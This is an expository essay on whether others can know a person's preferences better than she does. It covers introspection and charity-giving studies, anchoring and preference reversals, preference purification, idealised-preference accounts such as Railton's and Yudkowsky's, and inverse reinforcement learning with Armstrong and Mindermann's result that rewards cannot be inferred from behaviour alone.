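People might be less honest with themselves about how much they care about others than about how much they care about kitchens, which isn't a sensitive subject. To study this, researchers can offer people choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. If a man chooses $4 for himself over $6 for the charity, but $6 for the charity over $3 for himself, then a dollar for the charity is worth between 50 and 67 cents to him. The researchers can then ask him how much he wanted each outcome and compare his answers with his choices. In *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, Carlson, Yu and Crockett tried an early version of this with 71 people.

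*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, by Carlson and colleagues, reports five experiments with a total of 2,191 people. Participants' reports of what they wanted correlated strongly with what their choices implied, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted how much participants cared about benefiting others, and the participants' reports changed to match. This is good evidence that people weren't just repeating a fixed opinion of themselves, such as "I'm a generous person".

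But the experiments also found that people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to distort how much they wanted to help others. Some may have been deceiving themselves, while others may only have wanted to look better to the researchers. Either way, an observer has more reason to doubt a man's claim about how much he cares about charity if the man thinks he ought to be generous but usually keeps the money. The observer would do better to count the man's choices than to trust his own impression, since observers were less accurate overall.

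### Why the results differ

The shoppers who denied that position mattered were asked a different question from the people who knew how much they cared about kitchens. Few shoppers would think of position as an influence. Morris and colleagues asked only about the attributes in the table, so a participant who slightly favored whichever home appeared on the right had no way to say so, and could still have got a perfect score for reporting how much each attribute mattered to her.

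Some of the pattern depends on what people are asked about. Nisbett and Bellows's participants were accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that academic credentials count, and inaccurate about what influenced their liking, where the real influences were less obvious. But this doesn't explain why observers did as well as participants in that study and worse in the newer ones. The use of averages is a more likely reason. An observer who knows only what people in general care about can predict an average, but won't know that a particular woman cares only about traffic. This is partly conjecture, because Nisbett and Bellows's design couldn't measure what individual participants knew about themselves.

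The format of the question can't be the whole explanation for these errors. An open question such as "Why did you choose that?" can sound like a request to justify the choice, and "because it was on the right" is no justification, so people might do better with a scale for each possible influence. But Nisbett and Bellows's participants answered on seven-point scales and were still wrong about liking, and the shoppers were wrong even when the interviewer suggested the right answer. None of these studies varied the format while keeping everything else the same.

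The results depend more on what the researchers count as the truth. The woman who said she chose the stockings for their knit may know very well that she cares about the knit, and have no idea that the last pair looks better made to her because she saw it last. She understands her choice if researchers judge her by the weights she gives to different features, but not if they ask what made her pick that pair. The same person could show both results at once, and this may be the best way to reconcile the old studies with the new ones. But nobody measured both in these experiments, so this is a conjecture.

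If this is right, Tom can probably tell Ruth how much he cares about pay, long hours and interesting work when he compares careers. He may be much less able to tell her whether the law interests him because his father talks about it so well. And if he believes that a grown man shouldn't need his father's approval, his denial that he wants it is less reliable than what he says about the hours. None of the experiments involved a choice this important or a motive that had developed over twenty years, and Ruth has known Tom for far longer than the experiments lasted.

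People may also be able to learn to notice more of what happens in their own minds. In a famous experiment, people concentrating on another task failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss some of their own mental processes for the same reason, and could become aware of them by paying attention. For example, someone asked how common murder is may try to think of cases and judge by how easily they come to mind. She might notice this if she paid attention to it, though she would not notice how her memory found the cases.

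Morris says there is much indirect evidence for his proposal but very little direct evidence. Much of the evidence comes from therapy, where patients report becoming aware of thoughts they had barely noticed before, but suggestion may have shaped these reports, as it may have shaped those of Freud's patients. The participants who chose homes did well after being told to watch how they were choosing, but there was no comparison group that hadn't been told to do so. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that people might be more accurate if researchers alerted them beforehand or coached them in introspection.

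Morris and colleagues suggest a better test, using subtle visual cues that can change how people weigh attributes in ways they would find hard to predict. If trained participants could report the change and untrained ones couldn't, it would be hard to attribute the difference to guesswork. The stockings would work less well as a test, because a shopper who noticed that she was drawn to the right-hand pair would probably put it down and look at the others again.

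## Whether there is an underlying preference to discover

When Morris and colleagues scored people's reports about rental homes, they assumed that each person had cared about each of the nine attributes to some definite degree. That is plausible for someone who has just made a hundred choices. It is less obvious that Tom has a definite preference when Ruth tells him he would rather be a teacher than a lawyer. He may never have compared the two careers and have no preference until she asks. He may have a settled preference but fail to act on it because he is misinformed or weak-willed. Or Ruth may mean what he would want if he knew what both jobs were like, which need not match anything in his mind now. She can know his preference better than he does only if he has one, or would have one if he knew more.

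### Preferences that the question helps to make

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or making a choice, so it depends partly on how the question or choice is presented. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec looked for such preferences by offering 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The average shop price was about $70, but the researchers didn't mention prices. They first asked each student whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number ($25 if it ended in 25). Then she stated the most she would pay for each. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

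Psychologists call a number like this an anchor, because people's later estimates tend to stay near it. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. For the cheaper of two wines, the averages were about $28 and $9. If the students had known what a keyboard was worth to them, two digits from an official number should not have changed their offers.

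But the bids were orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the other one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would certainly pay $5 for the ordinary wine and certainly not pay more than $30. At $25 she could answer either way, and she happens to say yes. When she then states her highest price, she has to name at least $25 to be consistent, and more for the better wine. Her answers will look as orderly as if she had known her prices all along. The economist Gary Becker made a similar point in 1962 when he showed that shoppers who chose at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a product when its price rose.

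The students might have been unsure how much they would enjoy the products, so the researchers also used an unpleasant noise that people could hear before they priced it. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a high-pitched scream. Each student turned the first three digits of their social security number into dollars and cents, and said whether they would hear the noise again for that sum. Then they named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and the others asked for $5.76. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

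Bidding against one another didn't correct the students' prices. In another experiment, groups of six to eight competed for the chance to earn money by listening to noises, after the researchers mentioned either 10 cents (the low anchor) or a dollar (the high anchor). Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed apart. Listeners earned an average of 8 cents per noise in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups.

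To check whether students took the suggested sums as hints about what the noise was worth, the researchers played 44 students three different noises and mentioned 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising order for some and falling order for the rest. By the third noise everyone had been given the same three sums, so anyone treating them as information should have reached the same view whatever the order. But those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, so the first sum still mattered more than the latest one.

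The anchors don't seem to have changed how much people disliked the noise. The 90 students also ranked 300 seconds of it against other annoyances, and on average they placed it between missing a bus by a few seconds and finding they had bought spoiled milk. The digits had no detectable effect on this ranking. So there was probably a fact about how much a student disliked the noise, even if there was no exact sum of money that would make up for it.

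It is also unclear how strong such effects usually are. In 2012 the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used a similar procedure with ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring. But if the original results are roughly right, an observer who had seen a student's social security card could have predicted her bid for the keyboard better than she could. He would not have known what the keyboard was worth to her, because she had only a rough range until the experimenters asked. He might have known that range better than she did, for instance by remembering what she had refused to pay for similar things.

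### Reversals and noise

People's rankings can also change with how they are asked. Suppose one lottery ticket gives a 90% chance of $10 and another gives a 10% chance of $80. A woman offered either ticket may choose the safer one but, when asked what each is worth to her, say $7 for the safer ticket and $9 for the riskier one. Her prices then rank the tickets in the opposite order from her choice. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in 1971, and many researchers have since concluded that people have no stable preference between the tickets and work one out each time they are asked.

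This conclusion may be too quick, according to O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. People make random errors when they choose and when they name prices, and the errors may be larger in one task than in the other. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth exactly $10 to each of 1,000 people, and someone offers them $12 instead. They should all take the money. But suppose each person acts as if the ticket were worth $10 plus a random error ε, which averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The probability that she favours the money is then:

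P(ε < 12 − 10) = Φ(2 / σ)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If σ is 2 when people choose, about 84% will choose the money. If σ is 4 when they name prices, only about 69% will price the ticket below $12. People would seem more cautious when choosing than when naming prices, although nobody's preference had changed.

Random error can't explain every difference between the two tasks if errors are equally likely in both directions. Someone who truly prefers the money will then favour it more often than not in both tasks, so her probability of favouring it lies between 50% and 100% in each. If she prefers the ticket, both probabilities lie between 0% and 50%. Either way, they differ by at most 50 percentage points, and so do the averages for any group. If 90% of a large group chose the safer option and only 30% priced it higher, some of them must have lacked a stable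 preference, or their errors must have been more likely in one direction.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, 45% of the results fell outside the range that stable preferences allow, and they could rule out chance for only 20%. But these tests are weak because they use only group proportions. Researchers can learn more when the same people both choose and name prices. Someone who says a ticket is worth $6 to her, when most people say $10, should be more willing than most to give it up for $9.

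The researchers had such data for 84 sets of decisions and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. In about half the sets, people were more cautious when naming prices than when choosing, which contradicts the usual claim that they are more cautious when choosing. The rejections depend on assuming that preferences and errors both follow bell curves. People may also have stable preferences that one way of asking consistently distorts, which would produce the same rejections.

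Someone who reverses her choice may only have been careless, so the reversal doesn't show an observer that she lacks a preference. But carelessness can't explain the bids for keyboards. People with high social security numbers offered three times as much as people with low ones, and errors unrelated to the numbers would not produce that difference.

### Preferences hidden by error

Many economists respond to such findings by trying to separate people's preferences from their mistakes. They ask what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly, and treat that as what she prefers. Hausman calls this preference purification. In the best-known version, the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

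An observer who "purifies" a person's preferences, by removing what he takes to be errors, can contradict what she has said. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a proposal for doctors whose patient is unconscious. Before she fell ill, the patient answered survey questions about risky treatments, but her answers conflict. The doctor uses them to estimate how she values different states of health, how far she exaggerates or plays down probabilities, and how much more she minds losses than she welcomes equal gains. He then corrects the probabilities, removes the extra weight she gives to losses, and calculates which treatment she would choose. He may give her a treatment that she rejected in the survey, because he believes he knows what she would have said if she had thought clearly.

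Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, are more cautious. They want to judge what is better for someone from her choices alone, without guessing at the aims behind them. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of day, the order of a menu or an anchor, which may affect her choice but which an adviser has no reason to count in favour of any option. They then define a relation P\*:

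x P\* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is available.

If a man never picks tea when he could have coffee, whatever the time of day and however the waiter describes the drinks, he unambiguously chooses coffee over tea. If he does pick tea, but only when it comes first on the menu, he doesn't unambiguously choose either drink over the other.

One attraction of P\* is that it never forms a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose a man has coffee P\* tea, tea P\* juice and juice P\* coffee, and a waiter offers him all three. He can't choose tea, because coffee is available. He can't choose juice, because tea is available, or coffee, because juice is. But he has to choose something, so the three rankings can't all hold.

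But the relation often gives no answer. Suppose a student would pay at most $9 for a bottle of wine after hearing a low number and at most $28 after hearing a high one. An observer can say that she is better off with the wine than with $5, and better off with $40 than with the wine. He can't say whether she is better off with the wine or with an amount between $9 and $28. This seems right if she had only a rough range in mind to begin with. Bernheim and Rangel would likewise leave the options unranked when someone chooses fruit for next Tuesday's lunch but cake when Tuesday comes. One could argue that the earlier choice shows what she wants because she made it calmly, or that the later one does because only a person standing in front of a cake appreciates what it offers. Asking her which choice she would rather follow doesn't settle it, since her answer could also depend on whether she is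 asked before lunch or during it.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow an observer to set aside some choices, where there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who know that cars drive on the left but look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit. Their choices when they have noticed the traffic show what they prefer. Bernheim and Rangel therefore define a mistake as a choice that someone makes in a suspect situation and contradicts in situations that are not suspect.

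On this definition, an observer can often be right about a mistake without knowing anything unusual about the person. A passer-by who pulls a tourist back from the kerb knows better than the tourist where the bus is coming from, but not whether the tourist wants to live. The same is true of household energy, where several suppliers sell exactly the same product and customers often fail to find the cheapest tariff. Infante and colleagues accept that it's reasonable to call this a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking anyone's opinion of them.

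### The objection that there is no rational agent inside

But people often have no fixed valuation for an observer to discover. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug would typically sell it for no less than $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. People seem to mind losing a mug more than they enjoy gaining one. It is hard to see why this should double the mug's value, but neither group was mistaken about what they were valuing. An observer who wants to correct their valuations has to decide whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and the experiment gives no basis for choosing.

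Infante and colleagues develop the objection with a man called Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for Joe's health and how much Joe would enjoy the cake, but it may not follow that one is better than the other. If it doesn't, he can, like Joe, take whichever catches his eye, without any error of reasoning.

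According to Infante and colleagues, people who assume there is an underlying preference to discover are picturing a rational agent inside the human being. This agent has complete and consistent preferences, but ordinary human psychology distorts how they are expressed. Economists explain the distortions in detail, but not how the inner agent got its preferences. The objection applies more to Thaler and Sunstein than to Bernheim and Rangel, whose relation can leave cake and fruit unranked. Still, Infante and colleagues think that Bernheim and Rangel also purify choices when they discard suspect ones. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank some pairs of options.

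The statistician Leonard Savage once had to decide whether he had made a mistake of this kind. The French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain sum. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000, and together these preferences broke the rules of his own theory of rational choice. He then imagined drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes:

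| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sum | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11% chance | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 10% chance | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

In each pair, the last 89 tickets pay the same whichever option Savage takes, so only the first eleven can matter, and for those both pairs offer the same choice. He switched to the 11% chance and said he had corrected an error, though he still found his first answer attractive.

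A friend who knew Savage's theory could have correctly told him in advance that his answers conflicted. It is less clear that the friend could have told him which one to give up, since Savage could have restored consistency by taking the gamble in the first pair instead. He may have discovered that he had preferred the 11% chance all along, but it seems at least as likely that he formed that preference while looking at the tickets.

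Defenders of purification don't have to assume a hidden agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, roughly reasoning well, from structural rationality, roughly having attitudes that fit together, and argues that structural rationality is enough to explain what purification is about. An economist could then ask which consistent set of preferences best fits what a person already thinks, without supposing that the set is stored anywhere inside her. This seems an improvement, but several consistent sets may fit equally well. A student could consistently value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, and an economist who picked one for her would be making a decision she hadn't made.

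### What a better-informed person would want

An observer may not need to find a preference that anybody already has. An idealised preference is what a person would want, or want for themselves, with more information, clearer thought or longer reflection. The American philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential account of it in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, but water would help.

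Railton describes an improved Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and can imagine all of it vividly. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take Lonnie's place. The answer is water, so water is in Lonnie's interest even while he is asking for milk. Lonnie-Plus has to be an adviser because what he wants for himself would often be useless to Lonnie. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't want to see a doctor because he already knows what is wrong, but he would want Lonnie to see one.

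On this view, an observer can easily know something about a person's preferences that the person doesn't. A pharmacist who notices Lonnie's dry lips may know what he would want with full information, even though he doesn't know it himself. She isn't contradicting him about his own mind, because he is right that he now wants milk. His first-person authority doesn't extend to predicting what he would want if he knew more.

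The pharmacist also needs to know what Lonnie cares about. He might gladly accept another day of illness for a taste of home, in which case Lonnie-Plus might let him have the milk. Lonnie probably knows more about this than she does. She can test her reading by telling him that he is dehydrated and seeing what he asks for. If he switches to water, that is fairly good evidence of what he wants, because he now knows the one fact that matters. The evidence would be stronger if he had read it on a chart rather than heard it from someone who plainly wanted him to drink water.

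Other idealisations change much more than one fact. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He starts from a case much like Lonnie's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who knows this should give him box B. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to what people would want if they had also grown wiser together. The machine would act only where their wishes came to agree.

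Yudkowsky saw that such an extrapolation could go wrong in several ways. The machine might be unable to predict what someone would want, which he called spread, or the person might turn out to want contradictory things, which he called muddle. He used distance to mean how hard it would be to get the person to recognise the result as his own wish. In Fred's case the distance is short, because he would accept box B as soon as he looked inside. If the distance were great, he would be bewildered by what his wiser self wanted, and perhaps no explanation would help. If none did, Fred could not tell whether the machine was right.

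The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that a fully informed adviser is possible when the choice is between whole lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel points out that knowing facts about a life differs from knowing what it is like to live it. What some lives are like also depends on not having lived others. His example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of living. An adviser who remembered a hundred other lives could not experience the Amish life as she does.

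The adviser might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all his memories back at the end. Sobel thinks this only postpones the difficulty. While living as a monk, the adviser might be sure that the monk's life was best, and while living as a gambler, he might be just as sure of the gambler's. When the memories return, he has to weigh them by some standard, and it isn't clear whose. Sobel also suggests that someone used to such vast knowledge might see his ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and think that self better off dead.

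Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that appreciating a life from the inside may require the character traits of someone who lives it. A devout nun and an irreverent satirist each see things the other would miss, but nobody can be fully devout and fully irreverent at once. Acquiring all the information would also change a person's character, and the changes might depend on what the person learnt first. If the adviser has become someone very different from Tom, Tom can reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should count as what Tom would want.

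These objections are convincing against a complete ranking of every life a person might lead. They are much weaker in the pharmacist's case, because Lonnie can learn that he is dehydrated without becoming a different person. Tom's case is in between. A year in a law office and a year in a classroom would teach him a good deal about both jobs, but they might also change him, and the year in the office might make him unable to enjoy teaching or make him long for it. If he would end up preferring whichever job he tried first, Ruth can't know what an informed Tom would want, because there is no single answer.

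Researchers could look for evidence of an underlying preference by giving many students the same facts about two careers in different orders and seeing whether their preferences converge. If they do, an observer who has the facts can reasonably claim to know what an uninformed student would come to prefer. In a study by Ariely and colleagues, students' preferences did not converge after they saw the same three sums of money, but those sums were arbitrary, and real facts about a job might bring preferences closer together.

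### Finding out what one values, or making it up

People often talk as if they had discovered their values. A man may say that he thought he wanted to live in the country until he tried it. One explanation is that people have beliefs about what they value, and feelings of pleasure or disgust are evidence for or against these beliefs. The feelings are distinct from the values, just as a thermometer reading is distinct from the temperature.

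If so, people should treat their feelings like other evidence, and discount a feeling that has another explanation. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that he values courtroom work. He spends a day assisting in court and feels elated. If elation is 80% likely when he values the work and 20% likely when he doesn't, the probability that he values it rises to 80%. But suppose his father was watching, which would make elation 80% likely even if Tom doesn't value the work, and 90% likely if he does. The probability then rises only to about 53% (0.45 / 0.85).

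On this account, an observer can sometimes understand what a person values better than the person does. Ruth may notice, even if Tom doesn't, that he comes home cheerful only on days when their father was in court. Tom has more of the evidence, since only he feels the elation, but Ruth may be better at spotting what else could have caused it.

The account assumes that these beliefs describe an underlying preference, accurately or not. If Tom's opinion of courtroom work settles as he gains experience, and would have settled in the same place had he started with the opposite opinion, it makes sense to say that he is learning what he values. If his opinion keeps shifting with his moods and his company, what he values may only be changing. People would probably say "I thought I wanted it" in both cases, so their saying it doesn't show which is happening.

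In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, proposed a different explanation. He suggests that people look at their past behaviour, ask what someone who behaved like that on purpose would have been trying to achieve, and then adopt that as their goal. The purpose was a fiction when they thought of it, but it becomes real once they act on it. He notes that this resembles the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory that people learn about their attitudes by observing what they do, but on Benson-Tilsen's proposal the purpose they infer needn't have been theirs before.

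One of his examples is that people who have agreed to display a small sign outside their house are much more likely to agree later to a large and ugly one with a similar message. They may have inferred from agreeing to the small sign that they cared about the cause, and then begun to care. Similarly, some participants in choice-blindness experiments came to like the picture that the experimenter had wrongly given them. This could also explain why the students in Ariely and colleagues' experiment stuck to their first prices, if each took her first answer as a sign of what the noise was worth to her.

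Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the idea is hard to test. People sometimes do the opposite of what it predicts, and treat one good deed as permission to skip the next. They may also keep up a cause only because their neighbours are watching. He suggests that if they have really adopted the goal, they should still act on it when nobody can see them. A deeper problem is that past behaviour fits many different purposes, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which one a person will pick. For example, infants pay special attention to snakes, and Benson-Tilsen wonders whether children later take this as a sign that snakes are dangerous, but then asks why they don't decide that snakes are good to eat.

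If he is right about some values, an observer who looks for them too early will find nothing. Tom may have spent his school holidays in the public gallery because it was warm and free. At twenty-two, choosing a career, he remembers those holidays and decides he must always have loved the law. He reads more about it, applies to law school, and after a few years does love it. Ruth could have told him, correctly, that he had only wanted somewhere to sit, but she would have been wrong to conclude that he didn't care about the law now.

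## Inferring values from behaviour

Tom may still be working out what he wants from a career, but people seem to have settled preferences about some things. Most travellers would rather not spend thirty hours in a transit lounge, and would say so if asked. A machine that books their flights could try to learn such preferences from their choices. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the late 1990s, and their equations show that choices reveal what a person values only if the observer already has a view about how good that person is at getting it.

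### From behaviour back to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. The machine learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer instead starts with someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the basic mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two motives. They thought reinforcement learning might describe how people and animals learn, and they wanted a way to give machines suitable reward functions. They also noted that a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of what someone does in each situation.

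Take a retired man who lives either in town or in the country and can move every January at no cost. When he is in town, he moves to the country at the next opportunity, and when he is in the country, he stays. Let t be his reward for a year in town and c his reward for a year in the country, and suppose he cares about each year 90% as much as the one before. If he starts in the country, his total reward is:

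c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c

If he starts in town and moves the following January, his total is t + 0.9 × 10c, or t + 9c. His behaviour is therefore the best he can do as long as 10c ≥ t + 9c, or c ≥ t. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the general condition, which requires the same comparison for every action in every situation.

An observer who sees a man choose to live in the country rather than the town learns only that he likes the country at least as much. Rewards of 1 for the country and 0 for the town fit his behaviour, but so do 100 and −100. Even 0 and 0 fit, because a man who doesn't care where he lives might choose either. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives the country 1 and the town −1, so a man who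 only slightly preferred the country would appear to prefer it as strongly as the scale allows.

Some tasks don't require an observer to identify what a person values. Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a machine could perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovered that function. But an observer who claims to know a person's values better than she does needs more than the ability to copy her behaviour.

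More evidence can also remove some of the ambiguity. If the man had to pay to move, the observer could see how high the price had to be before he stayed in town. The observer could still add the same amount to every reward, or double them all, without changing which behaviour was best, but neither change would affect the man's order of preference. So far, the observer has assumed the man never makes a mistake.

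### Choices made with some randomness

Most later researchers allow for mistakes by using a noisy-choice rule, a general form of the one that Morris and colleagues applied to choices between two homes:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates exp(β × value) for each option and divides each result by the sum of them all. β again stands for the chooser's reliability, and here the observer has to assume a number for it. If β is 0, the chooser picks at random.

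Suppose an observer wants to know whether a traveller cares more about time or money. A cheap connecting flight is worth 0 to her in either case. A direct flight, which costs more, is worth +1 if she cares more about time and −1 if she cares more about money. The observer starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5, then sees her book the direct flight three times.

If β is 1, a traveller who values time will book the direct flight with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, and one who values money will book it with probability of about 0.27. The chance of three direct bookings in a row is about 0.39 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so after seeing three, the observer's probability that the traveller values time rises to 0.39 / 0.41, or about 0.95. If the observer thinks she books without much attention, and sets β at 0.2, the probability rises only to about 0.65.

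Now she says, "I want the cheapest." Suppose people who value money are three times as likely to say this as people who value time. The probability that she values time is then:

| Assumed β | After three direct bookings | After she also asks for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Her words and her bookings are the same in every row. Each direct booking multiplies the odds that she cares more about time by e^β, and her statement divides them by three. After three bookings, the observer will overrule her statement if e^(3β) is greater than 3, that is, if β is above about 0.37. An observer who sets β at 1 will therefore conclude that she cares more about time, while one who sets it at 0.2 will believe what she said.

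The observer also has to make an assumption about how reliable her statement is. If he gives more weight to first-person authority, he might think that people who value money are thirty times as likely as people who value time to ask for the cheapest flight. Then even with β at 1, the probability that she values time is only 0.40.

The bottom row of the table describes a traveller who tends to choose the worse option by her own standards. Her behaviour can't rule this out, even though it sounds absurd. If she books the direct flight 73 times out of 100, she might value time and have a β of 1, or value money and have a β of −1. Both explanations predict the same bookings because the rule contains only the product of β and value, and (+1) × (+1) equals (−1) × (−1).

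### Absurd explanations that fit perfectly

The problem does not depend on the noisy-choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's complete policy, π, meaning what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, is the procedure, with all its errors, that turns a reward function into actions. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if they produce it together:

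p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So even an observer who can predict everything a person will do can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose an airline's website offers travel insurance. If the airline has ticked the box in advance, the traveller leaves it ticked and pays. If the box is empty, she leaves it empty. Perhaps she doesn't want insurance and fails to notice the tick. Or perhaps she does want it and fails to notice the empty box. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three further explanations that would fit this behaviour, or any other:

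| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her actual behaviour, whatever the rewards |

The greedy explanation is that the traveller wants insurance when the box is ticked, doesn't want it when the box is empty, and never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy explanation is that she dislikes everything she does but does it anyway. The indifferent explanation is that she doesn't care about anything, and that her behaviour would be the same if she did.

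A machine that chose the wrong explanation could do a lot of harm. If it accepted the greedy explanation, it would never correct her, and if it accepted the anti-greedy one, it would try to reverse all her choices. It can't find a safe compromise either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, whatever the machine does, it will fall short under some reward function by at least half the maximum possible amount. They compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

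### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious reply is that scientists regularly face countless theories that fit the same observations, and they prefer the simple ones. The idea of an anti-greedy traveller seems needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest available. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, which is what she does in each situation. Running it takes very little extra code, so no explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. The absurd explanations are only slightly longer than that description, because each consists of the policy plus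 a few short instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever she does".

They also argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include what the person's mistakes are and how large they are. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, a full account would have to include how much the social security numbers distorted each student's price for each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, which had caught Savage out. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't settle such questions, a sensible explanation must contain information that the policy lacks.

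Suppose the shortest description of everything the traveller would do is a million bits long. The greedy explanation might add 100 bits, and a sensible account of her mistakes might add 10,000. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the sensible explanation would start with almost no chance.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. The lengths also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the traveller wants insurance or wants to avoid it. Any explanation has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and her planner pursues the reverse of what she wants, and reversing both takes almost no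 code.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Counting a program's running time still leaves the indifferent explanation among the simplest. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex still allows someone to use the indifferent explanation for half of the traveller's behaviour and the greedy one for the rest.

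A more promising reply is that the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might itself work by setting goals and planning how to reach them. If so, an observer who found the program might find her values inside it. He would still need a reason to call one part of it her values and another her mistakes. Infante and colleagues would also doubt that people contain any such rational part.

### What a normative assumption adds

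A normative assumption is a premise about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and it can't be derived from the behaviour itself. For example, the assumption "nobody wants insurance just because a box is ticked" rules out the greedy explanation but doesn't tell us whether the traveller wants insurance. To infer that, we need a further assumption, such as "her choice is more reliable when she has read the price". If she declines insurance whenever she has read the price, we can then conclude that she doesn't want it.

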